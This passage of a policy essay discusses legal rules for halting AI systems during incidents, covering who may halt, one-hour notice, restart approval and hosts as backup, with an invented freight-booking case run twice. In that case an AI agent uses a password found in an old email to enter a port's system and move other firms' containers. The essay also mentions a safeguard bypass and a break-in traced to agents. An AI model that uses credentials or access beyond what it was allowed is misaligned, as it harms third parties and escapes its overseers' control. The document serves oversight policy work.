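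A rule that requires halting an AI system when in doubt has to be limited to specific doubts. Reactor staff need to know whether the plant is within its limits and behaving as its safety analysis predicts, not the path of every neutron. Similarly, an AI engineer needs to know whether the agent is using accounts it should not have, or whether the monitor has stopped working. The response can also be partial, since taking away an agent's tools while letting it answer questions may be enough to make it safe.

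In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level, and it is debatable whether being unable to rule out that level should have triggered the promise. A regulator that had to approve the limit would have had reason to ask OpenAI to settle this question before the tests took place.

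Giving someone the authority to halt does not mean they will use it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 percent of cases, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. They are trained professionals whose own lives are at risk, so an engineer with an angry customer on the phone may do no better. The developer could therefore make halting the default for serious alarms, so that the system halts unless the person on duty gives a reason to continue within ten minutes.

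The reverse worry is that a junior employee could cut off thousands of customers on a hunch. California's refinery rule, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, lets any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, but gives the power to order one to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. The draft clause likewise gives the power to halt only to the qualified person on duty. That person will sometimes be wrong, and if a company punishes honest mistakes, soon nobody there will be willing to order a halt.

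### Notice and restart

The EU's AI Act gives providers between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. That may be soon enough for an investigator, but it is too late for a company that has to cancel a fraudulent order before a lorry leaves. The draft clause therefore allows one hour.

Reports written in the first hour will often be wrong, and lawyers may advise the developer to say as little as possible. The first notice should therefore contain only what the developer has halted, when, and what the recipient should check. The regulator could agree not to treat an honest error in that notice as an offence.

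A short deadline for giving notice does not speed up discovery. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so giving notice within an hour of finding it would have made little difference. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 break-in without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

Requiring permission to restart could make developers less willing to halt. A manager who expects the regulator to take a month may keep a suspect system running. The draft clause reduces this risk by requiring the regulator's agreement only after a breach of a safety limit. Restarting after a halt made in doubt requires only an independent review inside the company, which might take an afternoon.

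Anthropic withdrew two models quickly in June 2026, but it and the US government had not agreed beforehand on what would justify a halt or what would end it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June requiring the company to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. The letter did not give details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the concern involved a bypass of Fable's safeguards that the company considered minor. Access returned in stages up to 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the method.

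The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the secretary would have to decide within five days, with the order in force in the meantime. The bill doesn't set conditions for restarting, but the draft clause could use the same five-day deadline for the regulator's answer. If the regulator missed the deadline, the system would stay halted and the developer could go to court. This errs on the side of safety, but it could be very expensive for the developer if the regulator were badly run.

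### The host's part

Perez found no law in force that covers the machines that run AI systems, the chips inside them or their power supply. He proposes giving the authorities emergency powers to order the companies that control this infrastructure to interrupt specified activity when serious harm is imminent. The authorities would give reasons for each order and limit disruption to other users. Each order would expire after a short time unless they justified renewing it.

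The draft clause uses the host mainly as a backup. The main danger is that the host stops more machines than necessary, because it often cannot tell which of a customer's machines are running the faulty model. The developer can partly solve this in advance by giving the host an up-to-date list of which machines run which model, without revealing the model's contents. The two companies would practise using the list, because an untested one may well be out of date when the host needs it.

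Hosts will also worry about being sued by customers they disconnect. The law could protect a host that followed a signed order or waited the full 30 minutes for an answer. A company that hosts its own models would have only the regulator as a backup.

### An invented incident, run twice

In this invented example, a freight company uses a hosted AI agent to book space for containers. At 2:00 on a Saturday morning, a booking fails because a login has expired. The agent finds another password in an old email, uses it to log in to a port's scheduling system, and starts moving other companies' containers to make room, making one change every two minutes. The developer's automatic check should have caught this, but it compares only account names, and the port happens to use the same account name as the freight company.

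In the first version, nobody has the duty to act first. At 2:20 the host notices unusual traffic and emails the developer's support address, which nobody reads at night. The port's night staff ring the freight company at 3:10, but its office is closed until 7:00. When the manager arrives, she keeps the agent running because the day's deliveries depend on it, and asks the developer whether the model is faulty. An engineer at the developer reads both messages at 8:30 and suspects that the customer has set up the agent wrongly. The engineer and the manager argue until 11:00, when the freight company switches the agent off.

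In the second version, the draft clause is in force. The host's warning goes to the developer's duty engineer, who opens it at 2:22. She cannot tell whether the freight company has permission to use the port's system, so she revokes the agent's passwords at 2:32 and then notifies the port, the freight company's emergency contact, the host and the regulator.

| Event | No first duty-holder | Under the draft clause |
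|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the port's system | 2:00 | 2:00 |
| Host notices unusual traffic | 2:20 | 2:20 |
| Somebody able to stop the agent examines the warning | 8:30 | 2:22 |
| Agent stops | 11:00 | 2:32 |
| Port finishes cancelling changes still in its queue | 13:00 | 4:00 |
| Developer finds the same fault at two other customers and halts the booking tool for everyone | 15:00 | 4:30 |
| Hospitals that order supplies with the tool have a working fallback | 18:00 | 5:00 |

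The agent makes about 270 changes in the first version and 16 in the second. The time between the host's warning and the stop falls from 8 hours 40 minutes to 12 minutes. Of the 8 hours 28 minutes saved, 6 hours 8 minutes come from having someone awake to read the warning, and 2 hours 20 minutes from not having to argue about whose job it is to stop the agent. A developer could save most of this time without any law by staffing a desk at night. The clause would require the developer to do so and would give the host the right number to call.

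Several delays remain. The agent runs for 20 minutes before anyone notices, and the engineer needs ten minutes to think. The port takes almost an hour and a half to clear its queue, because only its own staff can do that. Finding the other two affected customers takes another half hour, during which the same fault could be doing damage elsewhere. If the host had noticed nothing until 9:00, the agent would have made about 210 changes before anyone had a duty to act.

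The duty engineer might also have been wrong. If the freight company had had permission to use the port's system, her halt would have lost the company a night's bookings and protected nobody. But she would have had the same information at 2:32, so under the rule for doubt she would still have been right to stop the agent.
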